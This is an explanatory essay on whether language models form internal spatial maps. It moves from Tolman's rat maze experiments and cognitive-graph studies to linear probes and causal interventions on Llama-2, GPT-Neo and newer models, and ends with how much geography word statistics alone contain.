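# Do language models build internal spatial maps, and how would we know?

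## What a cognitive map is and how researchers test for one

A cognitive map is an internal representation of where places lie relative to one another, which its owner can use to find routes it has never travelled. The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term in 1948 to describe what he thought rats acquire as they explore a maze. Psychologists and biologists have argued ever since over which animals have such a map and what would prove it. More recently, researchers have asked the same questions about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text to predict the next word.

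A language model will usually answer correctly that Lyon lies south-east of Paris, but very different things could be going on inside it. Perhaps the training text contained that sentence, or one close to it, and the model reproduces it. Or perhaps the model holds something like a position for each city and derives the direction from the two positions. The output is the same either way. The difference appears only when the stored sentence runs out: with two villages that nobody has ever compared in writing, say, or after a bridge has closed and the usual road no longer gets anyone across. (Whether the model's stated confidence drops in such cases is a matter of calibration, the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right.)

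Researchers who study rats face the same difficulty, because a rat that runs to its food without a wrong turn may know where the food is, or may only know which way to turn at each corner.

### The rat experiments

In Tolman's day many American psychologists explained maze learning by stimulus and response. On this view, a reward at the end of the maze strengthens the turns that led to it, so the rat learns a set of habits, such as turning left at a particular corner. A rat that gets no reward should then learn very little. Hugh Blodgett tested this in 1929 with hungry rats that ran a maze of six choice points once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day. Two others found none until the third or the seventh day, and until then they kept entering dead ends. Soon after they first found food, their errors fell steeply, close to the level of the group fed from the start. Tolman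 and Charles Honzik ran a similar experiment in 1930, with fourteen choice points and food from the eleventh day, and saw the same sudden drop. The rats had evidently learned something about the maze while exploring it without a reward, which psychologists call latent learning.

Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found a persistent error, the claim that these experiments show unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. Being released from the maze at the end of a run, for example, may itself be a reward. The result also depends on how the rats spend the unrewarded days. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes a comparison by Karn and Munn between rats that explored the maze beforehand and rats that only got used to confinement. The kind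 of pre-exposure significantly affected later learning.

Even the strongest evidence for latent learning doesn't show what form the knowledge takes. A rat could learn which alleys are dead ends without knowing the direction of the food. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) tested for knowledge of direction with what is now called the sunburst maze. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, they first acknowledged a problem with their own theory that rats form expectations about places. If "this rat expects food at location L" means only that a rat trained on a path will run down that path, the theory makes the same predictions as stimulus-response theory and differs only in vocabulary. They therefore changed the definition so that a rat expects food at L if, when the trained path is blocked and several others are offered, it takes the one that points directly at L.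 An experiment can then test whether any rat does this.

The experimenters used 56 female rats. In training, a rat crossed a round table three feet wide, went through a walled alley on the far side, turned left, then right, then right again, and ran down a five-foot path to a food box. The only light in the room was a 5-watt bulb six inches behind the box. Over several days, each rat made the full run five times. Then the experimenters blocked the alley, removed the rest of the route and set 18 new straight paths around the table, ten degrees apart. Six were short because the room was too small.

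Three rats refused to choose a path. Nineteen of the other 53 (36 per cent) took path 6, which ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. If the rats had picked at random among the twelve full-length paths, four or five would have taken it. Only 9 per cent took path 9 or 10, the two nearest the blocked alley, where a habit of going straight on would have led them. Path 1, at the far right, was the second most popular, with 17 per cent. Tolman and colleagues thought this was because it was the last path on that side.

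The lamp offers another explanation, because a rat that simply ran towards it would also have taken something like path 6. Tolman and colleagues replied that the rats had faced the lamp head-on in training, whereas on path 6 it stood at an angle of 50 degrees. If the rats had treated those two angles as equivalent, they should have treated 40 and 60 degrees the same way and crowded onto paths 5 and 7 too, but only five rats took those paths. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) points out that paths 5 and 7 also lead very nearly to the food, so a rat with a map should have favoured them as well. Neither explanation easily accounts for so many rats choosing path 6 and so few choosing the paths beside it, and chance may have played a part.

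The replications that Kim collects do not support the short-cut result. Gentry, Brown and Kaplan built the same maze in 1947, with all 18 paths at full length. None of their rats took path 6, while 37.5 per cent took path 9 or 10. Moving the lamp, fitting a brighter bulb or adding nine training runs made no difference, although Tolman and colleagues had expected more practice to produce more short cuts. In 1948 Gentry, Brown and Lee trained 80 rats on a harder maze until they made almost no errors. When the usual path was blocked, 52.5 per cent took one of the two paths next to it, which pointed away from the food, and 5 per cent took the direct path. Birch and Korn also failed to reproduce the short cut in 1958. Young and colleagues seemed to succeed in 1967, in a closed maze from which the rats could not see out. But the training route had one left turn and two right turns, and the preference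 for the food's side disappeared once the experimenters balanced the turns, so the rats had probably learned to turn right.

People do not do much better. *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* (Wilson and Wilson, 2018) tested 60 volunteers in a virtual copy of the maze, in three groups of 20. When a light stayed above the goal in both training and test, the median choice was between paths 6 and 7. Under even lighting with no beacon, the median was path 9, beside the blocked corridor, and one of the 20 people took path 6. When the light moved to the other side for the test, the median was again path 9.

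Wilson and Wilson also asked everyone to sketch the maze afterwards. A rater who did not know which group each sketch came from gave 72 per cent of them one of the top two marks out of five. But the quality of a person's sketch was almost unrelated to the path they had taken or how accurately they could point at the goal. People can evidently draw a decent map when asked without having used it to navigate.

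### Two definitions and Bennett's objection

Researchers have used the term in at least two ways. Tolman used it to mean a memory of the surroundings that makes novel short cuts possible, as did John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, who developed the idea in a 1978 book. O'Keefe had helped to discover place cells, neurons in a brain region called the hippocampus that fire when a rat is in a particular spot, and these gave the theory a possible biological basis. He and Nadel contrasted two systems. One uses egocentric information, which gives locations relative to the observer, and covers habits such as "turn left here" or "head for that tree". The other uses allocentric information, which gives locations relative to the surroundings, and only this system is a map in their sense.

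C. R. Gallistel used the term much more broadly than Tolman, for any record of the environment's geometry in an animal's nervous system that the animal uses to plan its movements. By that standard, every animal that moves around has a map, remembered routes count as one, and the interesting question is how much geometry the record contains. A researcher who finds any spatial information inside a language model has found a map in something like Gallistel's sense, but the finding may not be evidence of a map in Tolman's sense.

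In 1996 the biologist A. T. D. Bennett took the demanding definition and asked what besides a cognitive map could explain an apparently novel short cut. The route may not be new to the animal, since an experimenter who has not followed a wild animal all its life cannot know everywhere it has been. The animal may also recognise a familiar landmark from a new angle and walk up to it. Or it may use path integration, which means keeping track of its position by adding up its own movements. Bennett found no study of any species, including humans, that had ruled out all three explanations, and he recommended that researchers stop using the term "cognitive map".

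Bouchekioua, Blaisdell and colleagues (2021) note in *Spatial inference without a cognitive map* that either of the last two explanations could account for the sunburst maze result. The rat could have used the lamp as a landmark. It could also have used path integration, as the lengths given by Tolman and colleagues show. If the alley points north, the rat went 18 inches north from the edge of the table, then 18 west, 18 north and 60 east, ending 36 inches north and 42 east of where it started. The middle of the table was 18 inches further back, so from there the food lay 54 inches north and 42 east, or about 38 degrees to the right of the alley. Path 6 ran 40 degrees to the right of the alley. A rat that stored only the direction and distance from the table to the food would have chosen correctly without knowing anything else about the layout.

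Later experimenters tried to close these gaps. Bouchekioua and colleagues count three studies that excluded path integration, two with pigeons and one with rats. In the rat study, by Roberts, Cruz and Tremblay in 2007, rats first learned their way between boxes A, B and D, at three ends of an enclosed cross-shaped maze, and later travelled from B to a fourth box, C. In the test they started at D, with the old alleys shut and two new ones open. They picked the alley that led to C, although they had never gone from D to C and so could not have stored the direction and distance of that trip.

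Bouchekioua and colleagues still see no need for a map. In their model, the rat remembers the vectors (direction and distance) from D to B and from B to C. Because both include B, the rat can add them to get the vector from D to C. This explanation is economical, but it may not be far from a map. An animal that can work out the direction between any two known places this way has most of what Tolman wanted from a cognitive map. Its stored vectors may not be consistent, though, so going by way of A could give a different answer from going by way of B.

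The best evidence from the wild comes from bats. Harten and colleagues (2020) tracked young fruit bats continuously from their first flight outdoors, which answers the objection that nobody knows where the animal has been before. The bats flew home by straight routes that were new to them. Sivan Toledo and colleagues (2020) also found frequent short cuts in the tracks of wild fruit bats. Kim accepts that the short cuts in Harten's study were new, but adds that the bats may still have used a landmark unknown to the researchers. That possibility is hard to rule out for any animal that can see a long way from the air.

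### Cognitive graphs and impossible mazes

A cognitive graph is an alternative to a cognitive map that supports much of the same behaviour. It stores places and the links between them, which don't have to fit together into one consistent layout. Psychologists call it a labelled graph if it also includes rough lengths for the links and rough angles at the junctions.

Suppose a traveller believes that the straight-line distance is 3 kilometres from A to B, 4 from B to C, and 10 from A to C. A graph can store these distances as labels on three links, but no flat map can show them all. A straight line is the shortest path between two points on a map, so A and C can be at most 3 + 4 = 7 kilometres apart (the triangle inequality). If the third distance were 5, a map could place A at (0, 0), B at (3, 0) and C at (3, 4). This limit applies only to straight-line distances, since a winding road from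 A to C could be 10 kilometres long. The triangle inequality is also only a first check, because distances can satisfy it and still not fit on a flat map. For example, four places that are all exactly 1 kilometre from one another form a pyramid.

A graph is enough for much flexible navigation. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, Chrastil and Warren (2014) let people explore a new environment freely and then sent them to targets, sometimes with a detour. People most often took routes they had not travelled while learning. They typically chose the shortest route over longer ones with an equivalent pattern of connections, so they had also learned something about distances. None of this requires a map, because a new sequence of known links is still a path through a graph.

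To distinguish a true map from a set of remembered links between places, Warren, Rothman and colleagues (2017), in *Wormholes in virtual space*, built a maze that no consistent map could represent. Volunteers in headsets walked through a virtual hedge maze, 11 metres square, containing eight objects. In one version, two invisible "wormholes" moved the walker 6 or 10 metres to another part of the maze and turned the view by 90 degrees, with no visible jump. Everyone also learned the direct way from a home position to each object, so they had the information needed for a true map. In the test, they walked to one object, the hedges vanished, and they had to head straight for another. Someone with a true map should head for the object's real position, an error of 0 degrees, while someone relying on remembered links should head for where the wormhole had made it seem to be, an error of 45 degrees.

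The ten people tested on shortcuts in the wormhole maze missed by 37 degrees on average, compared with 4 degrees in an ordinary maze with the same layout. In a second experiment with eleven people, the average error was 42 degrees, and in two thirds of cases the target had swapped places with an adjacent object in the walker's memory. The wormhole maze was no harder to learn than the ordinary one. Nobody in the first experiment and only one person in the second noticed anything strange. When asked to draw the maze, people drew tidy plans with no crossed paths, although any correct plan of the wormhole maze must include crossings, so a neat sketch is again poor evidence of what a person uses to navigate.

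Warren and colleagues conclude that people navigate by a labelled graph. They rejected a badly distorted map as an explanation for the errors because a map gives each object one position. That position would have to lie somewhere between the two places where the object had appeared, but the observed errors went 83 to 94 per cent of the way to the wormhole position. Later modellers, however, fitted the labelled graph into flat coordinates and found that these could also predict the short cuts. Glennerster (2020), by contrast, had people point to targets in another wormhole environment in *Pointing Errors in Non-Metric Virtual Environments* and got the best fit from a model in which regions rotate independently of one another, which no single map allows. *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs*, by Peer, Brunec and colleagues, suggests that the same person may have both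 a map and a graph and use one or the other depending on the surroundings and the task. That seems the most sensible reading at present, and it means that "map or no map" is probably too coarse a question for a language model as well.

### Seven tests

Seven tests come out of this history, and researchers have since tried versions of them on language models.

A system has a *readable layout* if an outsider can recover the positions of places from it. Researchers look for this layout in people's sketches, in the firing of rats' place cells, and in the numbers a language model computes as it runs. But the layout may not exist until someone asks for it. Wilson and Wilson suspected that their volunteers worked out the plan only as they drew it. With a model, the experimenter's formula may supply part of the layout, or the positions may follow only from which place names tend to occur together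 in text.

*New routes.* This is the sunburst test, and it has to exclude the explanations on Bennett's list, each of which has a counterpart in text. The supposedly new route may appear in the training data. A phrase in the question may reveal where the goal is, as the lamp did. And a model that correctly says where a walker ends up after "three blocks north, two blocks east" may only have added up the moves, which is the text equivalent of path integration. Chrastil and Warren's result is another reason for caution, because finding a new route made up of known links requires only a graph. Giving the correct direction straight across unexplored ground is stronger evidence of a map.

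To distinguish a cognitive map from a cognitive graph, which need not have one consistent layout, the experimenter collects many judgements of distance and direction and checks whether a single set of positions could produce them all. The experimenter must look for a pattern in the errors, such as the consistent bias towards the wormhole, because careless answers can also violate the triangle inequality occasionally.

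*Independence from viewpoint* draws on the distinction between egocentric and allocentric knowledge. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tested for it with a cross-shaped maze in the second paper of their series. A rat learns to reach food by turning right from one arm, then starts from the opposite arm. It turns left if it has learned where the food is, but turns right and misses the food if it has learned only which way to turn. The equivalent test for a language model is to ask about the same scene from a different position or heading.

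*Use for new purposes* comes from experiments on latent learning, in which rats that had explored without reward used what they had learned once there was food. This criterion distinguishes a map from a skill that works for only one task. If a model trained to name the next turn on a route has acquired a map, it should also be able to tell which of two places is nearer.

*Revision* is modeled on a 1929 experiment by Hsiao, which Tolman and Honzik repeated with more rats. Three paths of increasing length led to food, and the two shorter ones shared a final stretch. When the rats ran into a block on that shared stretch, they backed out and overwhelmingly took the longest path. An animal that was only working through its habits in order would have tried the middle path first. To be evidence of a map, the correct choice has to come on the first attempt, since after a few failures ordinary relearning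 explains it.

*Causal use* means that the system relies on the layout when it answers. The simpler explanation is that the layout is there but something else produces the behaviour, as with the volunteers who drew good plans but walked elsewhere.

A system with only a cognitive graph can pass several of these tests, including revision and many versions of the new-route test, so a system may do well on most of the list without having a map. The middle five tests need only questions and answers. The first and last, which test what a language model holds and what it relies on, require looking at the computation itself.

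### Looking inside a language model

To run a language model, a program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These lists pass through a stack of layers, typically dozens. Each layer recalculates the list for each token and mixes in information from the tokens before it, so the list for "Georgia" differs after "Tbilisi" and after "Atlanta". The numbers at each layer are called the model's activations. The program uses the final layer's numbers to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

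No entry in these lists carries the label "latitude". To find out whether latitude is there all the same, researchers fit a linear probe. They run the model on the names of, say, a thousand cities and record the activations at one layer. Then they look for one weight per activation, plus a constant, such that

latitude ≈ constant + weight₁ × activation₁ + weight₂ × activation₂ + …

comes as close as possible to the true latitudes. With thousands of weights to adjust, a formula can match a thousand cities by luck, so the real trial is on cities that had no part in the fitting. It is stricter still to leave out whole countries. Otherwise a probe can score well on a French town merely because the activations contain "France".

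The usual score is R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for. It equals 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the true values, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the mean. A probe can have a high R² and still make large errors. If the latitudes of the test cities have a standard deviation of 20 degrees and the probe is typically off by 10 degrees, or about 1,100 kilometres, R² is still 1 − 100/400 = 0.75.

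A good score means that a simple formula can extract latitude from the activations, but it doesn't show that the model's later layers use it. Activations contain a lot of incidental information, perhaps including the number of letters in a city's name, which no one would expect the model to use to decide which of two cities is further north. Improving the probe can't establish whether the model uses latitude, because a probe only records what happens in the model without changing it.

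A causal intervention tests whether a model uses the spatial information that a probe finds in its activations. Researchers change the activations and check whether the model's answers change as a hypothesis predicts. Suppose a model correctly answers that Oslo is north of Rome. A researcher shifts the activations for "Oslo" along the direction that the probe associates with latitude until the probe's reading drops from 60 degrees to 30, then runs the remaining layers. If the model relies on this latitude, it should now answer that Oslo is south of Rome. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't using the information at that spot.

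The comparison needs two controls. First, a shift of the same size in a random direction should not have the same effect. If it does, the researcher has merely damaged the computation. Second, the model should still answer that people in Oslo speak Norwegian. If the intervention has turned Oslo into a different city, the result isn't evidence about latitude in particular. A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the model may also store the same information in another place that the researcher did not change.

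## Reading latitude and longitude from Llama-2

Interest in maps inside language models grew quickly after *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, in which Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract an actual map of the world from the Llama-2 family of models. Meta had published the models' weights, so outside researchers could record their activations. Gurnee and Tegmark also tested Pythia, a family of mostly smaller models, and looked for dates as well as places.

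The main list in "Language Models Represent Space and Time" has 39,585 place names from around the world, including "Los Angeles", "Caspian Sea" and "St. Peter's Basilica". The names come from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. The list leaves out places whose articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, since a model may never have learned about such obscure places. A second list has 29,997 places in the United States, and a third has 19,838 in New York City, including schools, churches, bridges and public housing.

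Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model on its own and recorded the activations at its last token, the only one whose activations can reflect the whole name. About a quarter of the names in the world list ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They reordered these ("Iowa's Dallas County") so that the last token would not be the name of a state.

They then fitted linear probes by ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights:

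Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here A has one row per place and one column per activation, Y contains the true latitudes and longitudes, W contains the weights, and I is the identity matrix. The first term adds up the squared errors. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, so a larger weight lowers the total only if it reduces the errors by more than it adds to the penalty. λ sets the strength of the penalty. They chose it by leave-one-out cross-validation, which checks how well the rest of the training places predict each one in turn. The penalty is useful because the largest Llama-2 has 8,192 activations per layer, so predicting the two coordinates takes more than 16,000 weights. All the scores come from a separate test set.

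### How good the map is

The table gives R² for three sizes of Llama-2, measured 60 per cent of the way through the layers. The sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The figures in brackets are for a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden neurons.

| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 (0.90) | 0.80 (0.82) | 0.22 (0.20) |
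| Llama-2-13B | 0.90 (0.92) | 0.83 (0.82) | 0.24 (0.23) |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.91 (0.93) | 0.86 (0.87) | 0.36 (0.31) |

An R² of 0.91 leaves 9 per cent of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is √0.09, or about 0.3, of the spread in the true coordinates. If latitudes have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the typical error is 6 degrees, roughly the difference in latitude between Rome and Malta. The resulting world map is recognisable but too inaccurate for navigation. In New York, 64 per cent of the variance is unexplained, so the typical error is √0.64, or 0.8, of the spread. That is only a fifth smaller than the error from guessing the average position every time.

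The scores rose smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, and Llama-2 did much better than Pythia. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. The nonlinear probes scored at most about 0.02 higher than the linear ones, and did worse on New York, so a weighted sum of the activations captures nearly all the location information that either kind of probe could find. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation by showing that coordinates become linearly readable if how often two places occur together in text depends only on the distance between them.

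Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude made little difference to the probe's score, so the model apparently represents the location without being asked for it. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score more than Gurnee and Tegmark expected, and writing the name in capitals also lowered it somewhat. The position a probe reads for a place therefore depends partly on the surrounding text and on how the name is written, though the random tokens may only make the model recognise names less reliably.

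A probe score also needs a baseline, because a place's name often reveals its location. "Novosibirsk" looks Russian, and "Iowa's Dallas County" includes the state. To measure how well spelling alone predicts location, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, counted the sequences of two to four characters in each name and fitted predictors to the counts. Garg used the same names and the same split into training and test places, but no language model. The predictors reached an R² of 0.61 for the world, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York.

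Llama-2's activations clearly add information beyond spelling for the world and the United States. The 70B model's activations account for 77 per cent [(0.91 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61)] of the variation that spelling leaves unexplained in the world list, and 75 per cent for the United States. In New York, the 70B model's score of 0.36 falls within the 95 per cent confidence interval of the spelling score (0.29 to 0.37), and the 7B model's 0.22 falls below it. Many names there probably contain a borough or a number shared with nearby places. Gurnee and Tegmark thought the largest model's better result might mean that big enough models would eventually form detailed maps of cities, but Garg points out that larger models may just make better use of the clues in the names.

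### Leaving out whole countries

Kilometres are a poor unit for comparing a probe's errors across the world, because a 500-kilometre error matters much more on the crowded east coast of the United States than in Siberia. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also used proximity error. For Toulouse, for example, this is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to Toulouse's true position than its own predicted position is. The error is 0 if no other place's predicted position is closer, and random predictions score 0.5 on average.

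On the ordinary test set, Llama-2-70B had an average proximity error of 0.071. For a stricter test, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a new probe for each country, leaving out every place in that country, and then used the probe to predict where those places were. The error rose to 0.164, which means that for an average place, about one in six other places had predicted positions closer to its true location than its own prediction was. This is far better than chance, but much less impressive than one would expect from an R² of 0.91.

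Leaving out American states raised the error from 0.121 to 0.188. Leaving out New York boroughs raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance and agrees with Garg's result. The 7B model's errors were 0.170 with countries left out and 0.192 with states left out, so a model ten times larger was barely better at the part of the test that depends least on having seen neighbouring places.

In Gurnee and Tegmark's plots, the probe generally placed a country left out of its training data in the right direction but the wrong place. They took this as weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features in its own coordinate system, and that the probe memorises how to convert those coordinates into latitude and longitude. They found some support for this when they reduced the activations to their largest principal components, the few directions along which the activations vary most,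 and refitted the probe. With only a few components, the probe put places in roughly the right order from north to south and west to east, but it needed many more to predict their latitude and longitude accurately.

This explanation is plausible, but others also fit. As Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged, the model might encode only which country or region a place belongs to, while the probe learns where those countries and regions are. The probe could also place a missing country in the right direction because texts about it resemble texts about its neighbours. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reproduced the Llama-2 results and found that much of the same information can be decoded from static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it.

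A probe could use one set of activations for the latitude of cities and a different set for the latitude of lakes, and then there would be no single map. Gurnee and Tegmark also tested for this by training probes with one type of place left out at a time. The 70B model's error on the missing type rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so what the model encodes is largely the same for different types of place.

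### Space neurons

Researchers add the probe themselves, so Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for an equivalent among the model's own neurons. Each layer of Llama-2 contains thousands of them. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations and, depending on the result, adds a fixed pattern of numbers back to them. If a neuron's weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's, it will respond to location much as the probe does.

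The search found several such "space neurons", which respond to the positions of all the types of place in the lists. Llama-2 had learned only to predict the next token, so nobody had fitted these neurons to coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark called their existence very strong evidence that the model has learned spatial features and uses them. The neurons are weaker evidence that the model uses the features than that it has learned them, because Llama-2-7B has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the few that best match a probe will correlate somewhat with location even if they mainly do something else.

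To see what the neurons do, Gurnee and Tegmark set one at a time to zero while Llama-2-7B processed Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they listed the ten passages where the model's prediction of the next token worsened most. For one space neuron, all ten were about climate, and seven ended just before a code in the Köppen system, which classifies climates by temperature and rainfall. In the worst case, the model's loss rose by 2.1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, so that probability fell to about an eighth of its original value. For another neuron, the next word was "Europe" in five passages and "Western" or "Southern" in two more.

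Both neurons affect what the model writes about places. But a neuron for tropical climates and a neuron for Europe would produce the same two lists, even if neither encoded a position. The lists also contain only the worst cases from a large amount of text, and Gurnee and Tegmark give no comparison figures for zeroing randomly chosen neurons.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran a better experiment on time than on space. They fixed one "time neuron" at each of several values while the model completed sentences about a song, film or book, each cut off after "was written in 19". The predicted decade changed with the value, and they compared the effect with that of nine other neurons in the same layer. They did not do the same with a space neuron, so they did not show that changing a neuron's value changes where the model places a city.

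### Interventions on two smaller models

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried to supply the missing causal evidence. They used GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion). Their city names came from the 100 countries with the most cities in a public dataset. To distinguish cities with the same name, they added the administrative district, as in "London, Ontario", which also gives the model a good deal of information about the location.

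Before intervening, they compared distances between countries on the globe with distances between the models' activations and found that the two rankings agreed only loosely. The average Kendall correlation was about 0.2, which means the rankings put about 60 per cent of pairs of distances in the same order. Probes worked better. Unlike in Llama-2, nonlinear probes consistently beat linear ones, especially on GPT-Neo. Fitting a probe to real distances over the globe also improved the map, because the usual squared error treats 180° east and 180° west as far apart although they are the same meridian.

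For the first causal test, Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the model's final layer. They then changed the activations in an earlier layer in small steps that brought the probe's reading closer to the city's true coordinates. This made the classifier more accurate. Steps in the opposite direction made it less accurate, and random noise had no effect. Next they pushed Tokyo's activations towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil went up and those for Japan, China and South Korea went down, but not by enough to change its answer.

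The noise control is good evidence that the probe's direction matters to the later layers in some way. But pushing a city towards its true position gives the model information about the correct answer, and the experimenters added the classifier themselves and trained it to extract countries. The Tokyo test avoids the first problem, but the effect in that test was too weak to move the city.

Chen and colleagues therefore also tested the model's output. They gave GPT-Neo sentences of the form "London, Ontario is located in the country of" and changed the activations at the city's last token in layer 12. After 80 steps towards the city's true coordinates, the share of correct next words had risen by 0.18 percentage points. After 80 steps away from them, it had fallen by about 50 percentage points to nearly zero, which Chen and colleagues suggest was because the spatial information had been removed.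 GPT-Neo must therefore have been getting about half the countries wrong to begin with. That left plenty of room for improvement, which conflicts with their suggestion that better coordinates added little because the model was already close to the best it could do.

Damage to the activations is a more likely reason for the collapse. With a squared-error probe, the size of each step is proportional to the remaining error. Suppose each step changes the error by 5 per cent. Eighty steps towards the target shrink the error to 0.95⁸⁰, or under 2 per cent of its original size, while eighty steps away multiply it by 1.05⁸⁰, or about 50. The activations therefore end up about fifty times as far from where they started when pushed away from the target as when pushed towards it. A shift that large might ruin almost any answer. Chen and colleagues report no random shift of equal size for this test,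 and they left to future work how the intervention affects tasks unrelated to geography.

Their experiments show that altering location-related activations can affect what these models produce about countries, but not that GPT-Neo works out the country from a position on a map. The weak effects are not good evidence against this either, because the probe may have found the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examines this problem in Llama-2-7B, using people's birth years. The test replaces the component of one person's activations along the probe's direction with the value from another person, then checks whether the predicted decade moves towards the second person's. Fitting a probe without a penalty on its weights tends to produce a direction that fails this test. Gurnee and Tegmark used such a penalty, but Chen and colleagues' formula for their squared-error linear probe has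 none. Swapping the latitude components of two cities in this way would be a much better test of whether a model uses its map.

### Newer models

Outsiders cannot record the activations of the leading commercial models, so the newer evidence comes mostly from small models with public weights. The basic result holds up in these models. In the LessWrong post *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same list of places. This probe predicted three coordinates inside a globe, which avoids the break in longitude at 180 degrees. Its predictions were off by 535 miles on average, about the distance from Paris to Berlin. The test was somewhat easier than the original because it excluded about 7,000 places that the model could not assign to the right country.

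Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, tested models of two to three billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-2 families. They started from a hypothesis about how far apart the items should be, for example on a line or a circle. They then looked for a linear projection of the activations that reproduces those distances, and checked the fit on items they had not used to find it. In a geography task, they found structures that the models shared. They also ran the right kind of control, but on questions about time rather than geography. Adding noise to the relevant part of the activations harmed the models' reasoning, while the same amount of noise elsewhere had a negligible effect.

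Outsiders can analyse the output of commercial embedding models, which convert a text into a single list of numbers that search engines use to compare texts. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, studied several of these models, including some from OpenAI and Google. They chose a few examples from each end of a scale, subtracted one group's numbers from the other's to get an axis, and ranked everything else along it, without fitting a probe. The rankings recovered meaningful geographic order. With only a handful of examples, this method is much less able than a probe with thousands of weights to memorise where the countries are, so the result supports the idea that the embeddings already contained the order.

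The weakness at the scale of a single city may be partly due to training. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports probes of several model families on descriptions of locations within cities, including Los Angeles. Probe errors were lower for models with extra training that tied descriptions to locations than for the same models without it. Two versions of this training included the exact coordinates in the text. A third supplied the location as a continuous code instead and often did as well or better, particularly in the middle and later layers. So a model can acquire a finer map through targeted training, which is different from forming one from ordinary text.

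Larger models' answers are uneven in the same way. *GPSBench* (2026), a set of tests on coordinates, includes one in which a model has to name the place at a given latitude and longitude. GPT-5.1 got the country right 81 per cent of the time, the province 61 per cent and the city 13 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 14 models at naming cities, but it got only 23 per cent of them right, compared with 97 per cent of countries. This test measures a different skill from the probes, because the model has to turn written numbers into a name, and stronger models have come out since. But good knowledge of countries together with poor knowledge of exact positions is what we would expect from the Llama-2 probes.

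Causal evidence on newer models is still thin. In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 2 2B processes the word "near". For each of 249 British towns and cities, they wrote one sentence placing it "near the city of" and another placing it a stated distance "from the city of", ranging from five miles to a thousand. They copied activations from the "near" sentences into the distance sentences and measured how far the model's next-word predictions shifted towards those it made after "near". The effect was strongest in the early layers at the end of the number, such as the word "hundred" in "two hundred miles", and was weaker and more diffuse at the words "miles from". De Sabbata and colleagues call these results preliminary and attribute the strongest effect to a disruption of how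 the model processes the number. This kind of experiment can show that a stated distance influences the next word, but the model could respond to "two hundred miles" without using any stored position for the town.

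## How much geography word statistics alone contain

When a probe reads coordinates out of Llama-2, its success may reflect patterns in English text rather than anything particular to Llama-2. If the words around a place name already indicate where the place is, any program that records word associations will pass the readable-layout test, whether or not it has a map.

### Maps made from newspapers

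Psychologists were testing this idea well before large language models existed. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) checked whether newspapers use the names of neighbouring cities in similar contexts. They studied 50 large American cities, using mid-1990s samples of the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*, three to five million words each. Many pairs of cities never share a paragraph in samples that small, so they used latent semantic analysis, which compares words by their contexts. It counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph, compresses each word's counts to 300 numbers, and measures how similar two words' numbers are. Louwerse and Zwaan then used a standard algorithm to arrange the cities in two dimensions, placing cities close together if their names appeared in similar contexts. They used the true coordinates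 only afterwards, to check the result.

The two axes of the sheet formed a rough map, correlating with longitude and latitude at 0.61 and 0.32 for the *Wall Street Journal* and between 0.29 and 0.44 for the other two papers. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a nearly blank page, their average positions correlated with the true ones at 0.81 and 0.83. Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, which could create the pattern artificially, so Louwerse and Zwaan also counted how often city names occurred within a few words of each other in a trillion words of web text. They got correlations of 0.36 and 0.32.

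Word similarities alone can't determine which end of a map's axis is north. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) also notes this limitation, then argues that language can yield a geographical map without any spatial computation.

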